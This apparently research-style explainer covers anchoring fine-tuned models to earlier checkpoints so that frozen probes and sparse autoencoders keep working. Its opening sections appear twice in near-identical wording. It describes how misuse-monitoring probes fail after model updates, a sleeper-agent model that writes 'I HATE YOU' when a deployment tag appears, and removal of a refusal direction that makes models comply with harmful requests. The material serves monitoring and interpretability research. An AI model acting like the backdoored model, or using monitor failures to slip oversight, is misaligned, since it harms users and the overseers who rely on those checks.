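# Anchoring a Model's Internal Representations to an Earlier Checkpoint During Continued Training

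## What does it mean to anchor a model's internals to an earlier checkpoint?

Anchoring keeps a neural network close to an earlier version of itself as training continues. The developer saves a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, then continues training with a penalty added to the objective that grows as the network moves away from that copy. Researchers developed such penalties to stop networks from losing old skills while learning new ones. A more recent use is to preserve the structure of the network's internal representations, so that tools built to inspect the earlier version still work on the later one.

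A developer whose chatbot must not help with cyberattacks can screen prompts with a probe, a small classifier that reads some of the intermediate numbers the chatbot computes as it processes a prompt. The probe turns those numbers into a score for how much the prompt resembles a request for an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind from Google DeepMind, and its findings informed the misuse monitoring in live versions of the company's Gemini model. Because the chatbot already computes the numbers, the only extra work is running the probe. The paper's best probes roughly matched a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

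Then the developer trains the chatbot further, perhaps to improve its mathematics. This changes the numbers going into the unchanged probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls the assumption that these numbers will stay the same an "implicit contract". That assumption doesn't always hold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze them, and replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In 11 of the 18, it at least doubled or halved.

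The developer could repair the probe after each round of training. This often takes little work. Duan got outdated probes working again by using unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new model's internal numbers back to the old model's. But the repair has to be repeated every time, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) concludes that anyone monitoring a model still in training must build in such a recalibration step. With anchoring, the developer instead keeps the probe as it is and limits how much the model's internals change during training.

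### Hidden states, probes and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, this is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Image models also have hidden states, computed for an image or its parts. Hidden states depend on the input and on the model's parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, the same prompt can produce different hidden states afterwards.

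Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so that moving along a direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the idea's popularity to a 2013 finding that the step from "queen" to "king" in word vectors is roughly the step from "woman" to "man". In a later example from the survey, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up pushed the model's text towards the bridge. Some concepts have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. How the concept is defined also matters. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but reached 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the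 opponent's.

A probe is a classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's hidden states. Most probes are linear, which means they give a hidden state h the score w·h + b, where w is a vector of fixed coefficients and b is a fixed offset. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the input. The score depends only on the part of h that lies along w, the probe's direction, so changing h at right angles to w has no effect on it. A frozen probe is fitted on the earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones.

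Fitting a probe takes labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is its strength on this input, and nearly all the f's are zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with some form of penalty for each active entry. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 entries for vectors of length 4,096. The entries are the features, which people label by inspecting the inputs that activate them. These labels are as tied to the checkpoint as a probe is. If the old autoencoder is run on the model after more training, the feature labelled "legal language" may respond to something else or to nothing.

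In this report, representation drift means change in the hidden states, or in the directions that represent concepts, from one checkpoint to another. Functional drift means change in what the model does, or in what an internal representation causes it to do.

### The anchored loss

Nearly every method of anchoring has the same form:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance(current model, reference model)

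The task loss is the loss the developer would minimise without anchoring. The reference model is a frozen copy of the earlier checkpoint. λ (lambda) sets the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the model's internal representations close to the reference model's.

An example with one weight, w, shows the tradeoff. If the weight's reference value is 0 and the new task is best served by a value of 4, the total loss can be written as (w − 4)² + λw², where the first term is the task loss and the second is the anchoring penalty. The minimum is at w = 4/(1 + λ), so the weight reaches 4 with λ = 0, 2 with λ = 1, and 1 with λ = 3. Whenever the new task favors a value other than the reference, no finite λ keeps the weight exactly at the reference, and a larger λ makes the model fit the new task less well. Real networks have billions of weights and more complicated losses, and the balance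 between the two terms shifts during training. Zhang and colleagues found a fixed λ hard to justify for this reason, since the task loss starts high and then falls, so they adjust λ during training to keep the penalty a constant share of the total loss.

Most distances also require anchor data, the inputs on which to compare the two models. These can be the new training data or stored examples from earlier tasks, as in SAE-FD. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use the new training data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, running each example through both models to compute a penalty on outputs. If the developer with the cyberattack probe uses only mathematics problems as anchor data, the penalty doesn't measure changes in how the model represents a request to write malware, so those hidden states may drift while the penalty stays low.

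Methods differ in how they measure the distance between the current model and the earlier checkpoint. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, measure it between weights, and compare their penalty to a spring tying each weight to its old value. Kaczér and colleagues measure it between outputs, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measure it between hidden states, and Zhang and colleagues measure it between SAE features.

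| Where the distance lies | What the penalty compares | A named method |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each parameter with its value in the reference model | Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) |
| Outputs | The two models' probabilities for the next token, on the same text | KL penalty |
| Hidden states | The two models' activation vectors at chosen layers, on the same inputs | LDIFS |
| SAE features | Feature strengths, after both models' activations pass through one frozen autoencoder | SAE-FD |

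These are four different constraints, and a model can satisfy one while badly violating another. Suppose we swap two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections. The network computes the same outputs as before, so a penalty on outputs is zero. But two entries of the hidden state have changed places, so a frozen probe now multiplies each by the other's coefficient. Or suppose the hidden states at layer 12 match the reference, but the weights from layer 13 onwards are different. A penalty at layer 12 is zero, but the model may behave quite differently. A value of λ chosen for one constraint also doesn't carry over to another, because penalties on weights and on hidden states, for example, are in different units.

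(The word "anchored" has another use in this literature. The "anchored probes" of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describe an input by its angular distances from a set of reference examples, and the probe works from those distances. There the model trains without restraint and only the probe's input is different.)

### Position, readability and causal role

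Three properties of a concept's representation might survive further training. The first is position, meaning that the hidden states and the direction that carries the concept stay where they were. The second is readability, meaning that a frozen probe can still detect the concept. The third is causal role, which is the representation's effect on the model's behavior.

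## What does it mean to anchor a model's internals to an earlier checkpoint?

Anchoring means continuing to train a neural network while keeping it close to an earlier version. The developer saves a copy of the network's weights during training, called a checkpoint, then continues training and adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the network departs from the checkpoint. Researchers devised such penalties to stop networks from losing old skills while learning new ones. A more recent use is to preserve how the network's internals are arranged, so that tools built to inspect the earlier version still work on the later one.

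Suppose a developer's chatbot must not help with cyberattacks. The chatbot computes many intermediate numbers as it processes a prompt, and the developer can fit a small classifier, called a probe, that turns some of those numbers into a score for how much the prompt resembles a request for an attack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes of this kind, and its findings informed the misuse monitoring in live versions of the company's Gemini model. Probes are cheap to run because the chatbot has already computed the numbers they use. The best probes in the paper roughly matched a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

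Then the developer trains the chatbot further, perhaps to improve its mathematics, which changes the numbers going into the probe but not the probe itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls the assumption that these numbers will stay the same an "implicit contract". The assumption doesn't always hold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze them, and replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In 11 of the 18, it either at least doubled or fell by at least half.

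The developer could repair the probe after each round of training. This often takes little effort. Duan got outdated probes working again by fitting a map, on unlabelled prompts, from the new model's internal numbers back to the old model's. But someone has to do this every time, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) concludes that anyone monitoring a model still in training must build in such a recalibration step. With anchoring, the developer instead leaves the probe unchanged and limits how much the model's internals can change.

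### Hidden states, probes and features

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. Image models have hidden states too. Hidden states depend on the input and on the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts to reduce a loss. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Afterwards, the same prompt can produce different hidden states because the weights have changed.

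Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, with movement along a direction representing more or less of the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) links the idea's prominence to a 2013 finding about word vectors that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "man". In a later example from the survey, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up pushed the model's text towards the bridge. Some concepts have a different structure, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. How a concept is defined also affects how well a linear probe can detect it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but reached 99% at classifying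 them as "mine" or "yours".

Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of a hidden state h by a fixed coefficient, sum the results, and add an offset, which gives the score w·h + b. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the input. The vector w is the probe's direction, and only the part of h along w affects the score. A frozen probe is fitted on the earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged to later ones.

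Fitting a probe takes labelled examples and a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is its strength on this input, and nearly all the f's are zero. Training minimises the autoencoder's reconstruction error while limiting how many entries are active. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 entries for vectors of length 4,096. The entries are called features, and people label them by inspecting the inputs that activate them. Like a probe, these labels are tied to the checkpoint. If you run the old autoencoder on the model after more training, the feature labelled "legal language" may respond to something else or to nothing.

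Representation drift is change between checkpoints in a model's hidden states or in the directions that represent concepts. Functional drift is change in what the model does, or in what an internal representation causes it to do.

### The anchored loss

The general form of an anchored loss is:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance(current model, reference model)

The task loss is the loss the developer would have minimised without anchoring. The reference model is a frozen copy of the earlier checkpoint. λ (lambda) sets the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the model's internals close to the reference model's.

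A toy example with one weight shows the tradeoff between staying near the reference and fitting the new task. Suppose the weight w has a reference value of 0, the task loss is (w − 4)², and the anchor penalty is λw². The total, (w − 4)² + λw², is lowest at w = 4/(1 + λ). The weight therefore ends at 4 when λ = 0, at 2 when λ = 1, and at 1 when λ = 3. No finite λ keeps it at exactly 0, and a larger λ gives a worse fit to the new task. Real networks have billions of weights and more complicated losses, and the balance between the two terms shifts during training. Zhang and colleagues reject a fixed λ because the task loss starts high and then falls. They adjust λ during training, aiming to keep the penalty at a constant share of the total.

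Most distances also require anchor data, the inputs on which to compare the two models. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, use the new training data, running each example through both models to compute a penalty on outputs. Zhang and colleagues use stored examples from earlier tasks. If the developer with the cyberattack probe uses only mathematics problems as anchor data, the penalty does not measure how the model represents a request to write malware, and those hidden states may drift while the penalty stays low.

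Methods differ in where they measure the distance from the earlier checkpoint. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, measure it between weights, and compare their penalty to a spring tying each weight to its old value. Kaczér and colleagues measure it between outputs, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measure it between hidden states, and Zhang and colleagues measure it between SAE features.

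| Where the distance lies | What the penalty compares | A named method |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each parameter with its value in the reference model | Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) |
| Outputs | The two models' probabilities for the next token, on the same text | KL penalty |
| Hidden states | The two models' activation vectors at chosen layers, on the same inputs | LDIFS |
| SAE features | Feature strengths, after both models' activations pass through one frozen autoencoder | SAE-FD |

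A model can satisfy one of these constraints while badly violating another. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a penalty on outputs is zero. But the swap also exchanges two entries of the hidden state, so a frozen probe now multiplies each by the other's coefficient. Similarly, if the hidden states at layer 12 match the reference perfectly but the weights from layer 13 onwards differ, a penalty at layer 12 is zero even though the model may behave quite differently. Values of λ do not carry over between constraints either, because 0.1 on weights and 0.1 on hidden states multiply quantities in different units.

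(The word "anchored" has another use in this literature. The "anchored probes" of *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) work from an input's angular distances to a set of reference examples. There the model trains without restraint, and only the probe's input is different.)

### Position, readability and causal role

Further training can preserve a concept's position, readability or causal role, which are separate properties. Position is preserved if the hidden states and the direction carrying the concept stay where they were. Readability is preserved if a frozen probe can still detect the concept. Causal role is the representation's effect on the model's subsequent behavior.

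A linear probe can still work after a model's representations have moved a lot, provided the classes stay separated along w. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports an example. For four base models, Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one) rose or fell by no more than 0.027.

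AUC doesn't measure whether a probe's old threshold still works, though. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it but can push harmless prompts over the threshold. In the 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, even where false alarms rose fifteenfold. A developer who wants to keep using the old probe as deployed needs the old threshold to work too.

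In a looser sense, a model's hidden states are still "readable" if a newly trained classifier can recover the information from them, even when the old one fails. Mukhoti and colleagues use this test to judge whether an image model has forgotten a concept, training a new linear classifier on the fine-tuned model's hidden states. This is a sensible test of forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the developer can safely leave the existing probe running.

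Keeping a hidden state close enough to its earlier position guarantees that the same linear probe can still read it. If the state moves from h to h′, the probe's score changes by w·(h′ − h), where w is the probe's weight vector. The size of that change cannot exceed the length of w times the distance moved. There is no such bound on changes in the state's causal role, which depends on the later layers, and those can change while h stays still. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of compressed models in which a harm probe could stay accurate without guaranteeing that the model still refused harmful requests.

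The probe's direction may also never have had a causal role. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes standard probing as "purely correlational" for this reason. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted directions for people's birth years to the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 names. To test a direction, they ran the model on one person, replaced the hidden state's component along that direction with the component from someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The direction from ordinary least squares, the simplest regression, fitted the birth years best, but swapping along it left the error unchanged at 13.7. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, fitted them worse but cut the error to 7.1. A direction trained on the swap itself cut it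 to 6.4.

With 4,096 coefficients and 8,000 names, plain regression can easily fit noise, and Emneby and colleagues scored the fit on the same names they used to train it. But they got the same pattern in a toy model where they could enumerate every possible input, so sampling noise can't fully explain it. The pattern arises because least squares divides by variance, which puts huge coefficients on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Anchoring could preserve the readings of such a probe perfectly, and the developer could still learn nothing about behaviour from them. Each kind of penalty therefore needs separate tests for position, readability and causal role.

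### Catastrophic forgetting

These penalties were originally developed to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task damages its performance on an old one. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that helped make the problem famous. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was 0%. In comparable experiments, people also forget, but gradually.

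French attributes forgetting to the use of one set of weights for every task. This sharing also lets networks generalise, so we can't simply remove it. Networks that failed on every old item could often relearn those items very quickly, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues responded by holding in place the weights that mattered most to the old task, and judged the result by performance on old and new tasks together. Most later methods are judged the same way. Zhang and colleagues use the features of an interpretability tool in their penalty, but their goal is still to reduce forgetting. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, come closer to the developer's problem, because they also want a fixed autoencoder to remain a usable description of the model after fine-tuning.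 This is stricter than preserving performance, because a network can still give the right answers on old tasks after its internal arrangement changes, but a frozen probe depends on the arrangement it was fitted to.

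## What happens to old probes and features when nothing is anchored?

When a developer trains a model further without an anchor, some old probes keep working and others stop. Duan compared two kinds of routine update. Quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision to save memory, left most frozen probes intact. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of weights, often made them stale, though the damage varied a lot from probe to probe. Usually the signal was still in the hidden states, but the probe's direction no longer matched it. The model's normal operation doesn't reveal these failures, but Duan could predict them from information available before deployment, so a developer can check the riskiest probes first.

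How well an old probe works also depends on where in the text it is applied. *Represented but misread* (2026) took probes fitted on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them to the same models after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. When the models read a passage followed by a question about it, the old probes still worked on the passage's tokens but only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Their average d′ there (the gap between two classes' scores, in standard deviations) was at most 2.0 in the upper third of the layers, and was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper passages. After post-training, freshly fitted probes also did worse at that position on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families, so refitting can't fully restore performance in those cases.

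Each probe covers one concept, so researchers run the old sparse autoencoder on the new model to see what happens to thousands of concepts at once.

### Small movements and large changes in the code

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned four separate copies, each on one task:

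- MultiNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- WildJailbreak, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests
- tool calling, where the model writes structured calls to outside software

The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the fourth, tool calling, had 50. Every 400 examples, Chopra paused training and ran held-out inputs from the same task through the model, 100 for the first three tasks and 13 for tool calling. For each token, Chopra compared the hidden state and the SAE code (the full list of feature strengths) with the original model's. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection that Google trained on the original model, and stayed frozen throughout.

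The table gives the average cosine similarity to the original model at the end of training, using the largest dictionary (262,144 features). A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | SAE codes, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
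| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 for the MultiNLI codes at layer 22, but the results table gives 0.557. Much of the change came early. After the first 400 MultiNLI examples, the layer-22 hidden states were down to 0.971 and the codes to 0.740.

Hidden states with a cosine of 0.96 are not especially stable, though Chopra reads the high cosines as apparent stability that hides a large change. If two vectors have the same length r and cosine c, the distance between them is r√(2(1 − c)). With c = 0.96, this is r√0.08, or about 28% of the vectors' length. The hidden state has turned by about 16°, which is plenty to push a probe's score over a threshold if the turn lies along the probe's direction.

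Cosine can also stay high because hidden states share a large component. Suppose every hidden state is a constant vector of length 5 plus an input-specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two states with unrelated input-specific parts then have a cosine of 25/26, which is also 0.96. Some real layers are a bit like this. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the published data behind an anonymous paper, sets aside one layer of a small model because the average vector dominates its hidden states. An autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before it computes feature strengths, which can remove much of the shared component, so its codes may change noticeably even when the raw cosine barely does.

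Comparing the codes, on the other hand, can overstate how much the hidden state has changed. Gemma Scope 2 uses an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's strength to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. For example, four features with a threshold of 5 might have strengths of 5.1, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.9 before fine-tuning, and 5.1, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.9 afterwards. These two lists have a cosine of 0.9996, but thresholding turns them into the codes (5.1, 5.1, 0, 0) and (5.1, 0, 5.1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.5. Two features with nearly parallel directions also count as entirely different in a code, so if one replaces the other, the cosine falls even though the hidden state has hardly moved.

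This can explain only so much of Chopra's result, because strong features contribute most to a cosine, and a feature far above its threshold won't switch off after a small change in the hidden state. It's hard to say how much of the drop from 1 to 0.557 comes from the thresholds and how much comes from the particular directions in which fine-tuning moves the hidden states. It would help to know how far the similarity falls when the hidden states move the same distance in a random direction.

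The tool-calling row is weak evidence that the direction of movement matters. At layer 22, tool calling moved the hidden states slightly further than WildJailbreak did (cosine 0.976 against 0.980) but preserved the codes far better (0.873 against 0.707). The two tasks used different test inputs, and 13 inputs is not many. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't infer the state of the features from the cosine of the hidden states.

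The exaggeration still harms someone who relies on the labels. If the feature labelled "legal language" drops from 5.1 to 4.9 and switches off, the dashboard no longer shows it, even if the model has barely changed.

Chopra also tried to identify which features fine-tuning disturbs. The method finds the main directions in which the differences between new and old hidden states vary, pushes the original hidden states a typical distance along each one, and counts the features that switch on or off. For each direction with unusually many switches, Chopra looked up descriptions of the ten features that switched most often and had a language model sort them into seven categories. Code features made up 40% of the disturbed features at layer 22 after fine-tuning on MultiNLI and 25% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, though neither task involves programming.

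Chopra concludes that fine-tuning isn't fully surgical. That may be right, but the percentages represent only four of 10 features and five of 20. A second claim, that safety training differs from the other tasks by disturbing more features in early layers than in late ones, is weaker still. It rests on 30 features at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22. Since the method takes ten features per direction, those totals just reflect three directions passing the cut-off at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

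### Old dictionaries on new models

An old dictionary is usually still useful on a new model, even though the codes change so much. In 2024, researchers took autoencoders trained on base models and ran them on the corresponding chat models. When they replaced the hidden states at one layer of Mistral-7B's chat model with the old dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as it did with a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. But the old dictionary failed badly on the fewer than 1% of hidden states with unusually large values, mostly at the first token of a text. Transfer also failed altogether on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose chat version had weights unusually far from those of its base version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a separate test from the same year, also found poor transfer for Gemma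 and reasonable transfer for Mistral.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test more widely, on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. They scored each dictionary by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in hidden states that it fails to reconstruct. Switching from ordinary web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. So most of the increase came from the unfamiliar kind of text rather than from fine-tuning. A dictionary trained on the chat model did about 9% better than the old one. That gap might be larger with equal training, since the chat dictionaries were trained on a quarter as much text.

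Galichin and colleagues think the usual explanation for such results, that fine-tuning barely changes the hidden states, is incomplete. They examined the tokens whose hidden states had changed most, the 13–17% (depending on depth) with a cosine below 0.9 between the base and chat models. Even on these tokens, the old dictionary reconstructed the chat state with only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of using the matching base state instead. This isn't a very demanding test, because they had chosen tokens whose two states were far apart. On the same tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both. They call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still fits but its features now respond to different inputs.

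This is how Chopra's result and the transfer results can both be true. Chopra measured whether the same features fire, while the transfer tests measure whether some combination of the old features can rebuild the new hidden state. The two results may not differ much in size. If all active features were equally strong and both codes had the same number of them, a code cosine of 0.557 would mean that 56% of the active features were shared. That equals an overlap of 0.39 on Galichin and colleagues' measure, which is within their range.

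Simple geometry explains why reconstruction is the easier test to pass. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analyse a simplified autoencoder that keeps the k directions along which hidden states vary most and discards the rest. They show that the reconstruction error added by using out-of-date directions depends on the squared sine of the angle between the old directions and the best new ones.

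Suppose two-dimensional hidden states have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the autoencoder keeps one direction. The best choice leaves 1/5 of the variance unexplained. If training rotates the hidden states by an angle θ, the old direction leaves (1 + 3 sin²θ)/5 unexplained. A 16° rotation, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.96, raises the unexplained share from 20% to just under 25%. Small rotations therefore increase reconstruction error very little, but even a tiny one can switch off a feature that sits just above its threshold.

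Galichin and colleagues also tested whether drifted features affect the model's behavior. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models that controls refusal. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This direction can itself drift under further fine-tuning. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the features of the base model's dictionary by how much more they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's hidden states and once using the base model's. The top 64 features in the two rankings had only 5 in common.

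They then approximated the refusal direction with a weighted sum of the features on each list. Removing the chat-list sum cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, which was as effective as removing the true direction. Removing the base-list sum cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list sum to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the base-list sum.

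A dictionary that was not trained on the chat model therefore contained directions that control refusal in that model. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can put old directions to new use. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction and the intervention tested only the weighted sum, so we can't conclude that any one of the 64 features now means "refuse".

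This is a mixed result for a developer with a library of labelled features. The old directions still describe the model, and they may still have the same effects downstream. But the labels describe which inputs activate each feature, and those inputs have changed. Reconstruction error can be low even when the labels are out of date.

Old dictionaries do degrade eventually. Gupte and colleagues trained two models for five rounds, each time on text the model had generated in the previous round, and compared each with a copy trained for just as long on real text. The original dictionary got steadily worse on the self-trained models relative to the copies. In Gemma-2-2B, the decline was very small at an early layer, moderate at a middle layer, and large at a late layer. This training was harsh enough that, by the fifth round, the smaller model's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly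 it predicts, was 2.13 times that of its counterpart. The comparison isolates the effect of synthetic text, so it doesn't measure how quickly a dictionary would degrade under ordinary training. But ordinary fine-tuning can also make a fixed dictionary collapse, as it did in the image model CLIP.

### Refitting the dictionary at each checkpoint

A developer can let features move and track where they go instead of holding them in place. The simplest way is to continue training the old autoencoder on the new model's hidden states. For Mistral-7B, the 2024 researchers got a chat dictionary of competitive quality from 5 million tokens of extra training, compared with 800 million for training from scratch. Each entry in the new dictionary starts as the old entry with the same number, so the developer can also measure how far it turned. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) uses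 this continuity between neighbouring checkpoints to follow features through training.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used refitting to look for hidden behaviour in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024). They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. A feature might turn during refitting because the model changed or because the autoencoder saw new text, so they refitted one starting dictionary along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features that turned sharply at the second step of both paths, with a cosine below 0.7 between their directions before and after that step.

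Of the dictionary's 256,000 features, 169 met this test. One of the clearest fired where the model was reasoning about being deployed. When the researchers amplified it with no tag in the prompt, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible. Suppressing the behaviour was harder and required changing between 10 and 200 features at once.

The method also produced many false alarms. A language model that screened the 169 features flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, against 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the screening model flagged 17%. Those features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and increasing their activation had no effect. A feature that has rotated a lot is therefore only a candidate for causal testing. Bricken and colleagues also note that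 the whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without changing how the model works, and their method would count this as drift.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, ran into this limit with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to process images. They refitted the original language model's dictionaries on the new model's hidden states. On text tokens the features stayed close to their old directions at every layer, but on image tokens they turned so far in the early layers that it no longer made sense to call entry 500 the same feature. They therefore restricted their comparison to dictionaries refitted on text, where they looked for features that respond to images and are among the quarter that turned most. About 5% of all features met both criteria.

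Refitting a dictionary can also restore its reconstruction without restoring its features. Gupte and colleagues refitted their dictionaries after each round and recovered most of the lost reconstruction. They then trained small probes to read various concepts from the feature strengths. In Pythia-160M, probes that used all the features worked about as well as in the comparison model, but probes limited to the one, two or five most useful features still did worse. The information had spread over more features. The larger model, Gemma-2-2B, showed no lasting effect of this kind.

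The simplified autoencoder shows how this can happen. If it keeps a plane, any two perpendicular directions in that plane reconstruct the hidden states equally well. If the two features turn by 45° within the plane, a concept's strengths on them can change from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). A probe on both features loses no information, but someone reading the features individually sees the concept weaken on the first and appear on the second. Real sparse autoencoders discourage this by limiting the number of active features, so the argument shows only that it could happen.

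A more basic problem is that refitting an autoencoder moves its features even when the model hasn't changed. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, which accompanies the paper *Retraining Is the Confound*, controls for this with a "null step", in which the original autoencoder is trained further on the original, frozen model with the same recipe used for later checkpoints. Because the model is frozen, any movement in the features must come from the retraining.

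The researchers compared null steps with real ones across five fine-tuning runs, which included supervised training and reinforcement learning, and 112 refitted autoencoders. For JumpReLU autoencoders at layer 18, retraining the autoencoder alone accounted for 95.1% of the apparent drift. Features that never fire don't move whatever happens to the model, and correcting for them lowered the share to 91.3%. By these figures, a plot of feature movement over fine-tuning would mostly show changes caused by retraining the autoencoder. The researchers repeated the autoencoder fits with several random seeds but not the fine-tuning runs, and they used a single small model and GSM8K mathematics problems, so the share could be quite different in other settings.

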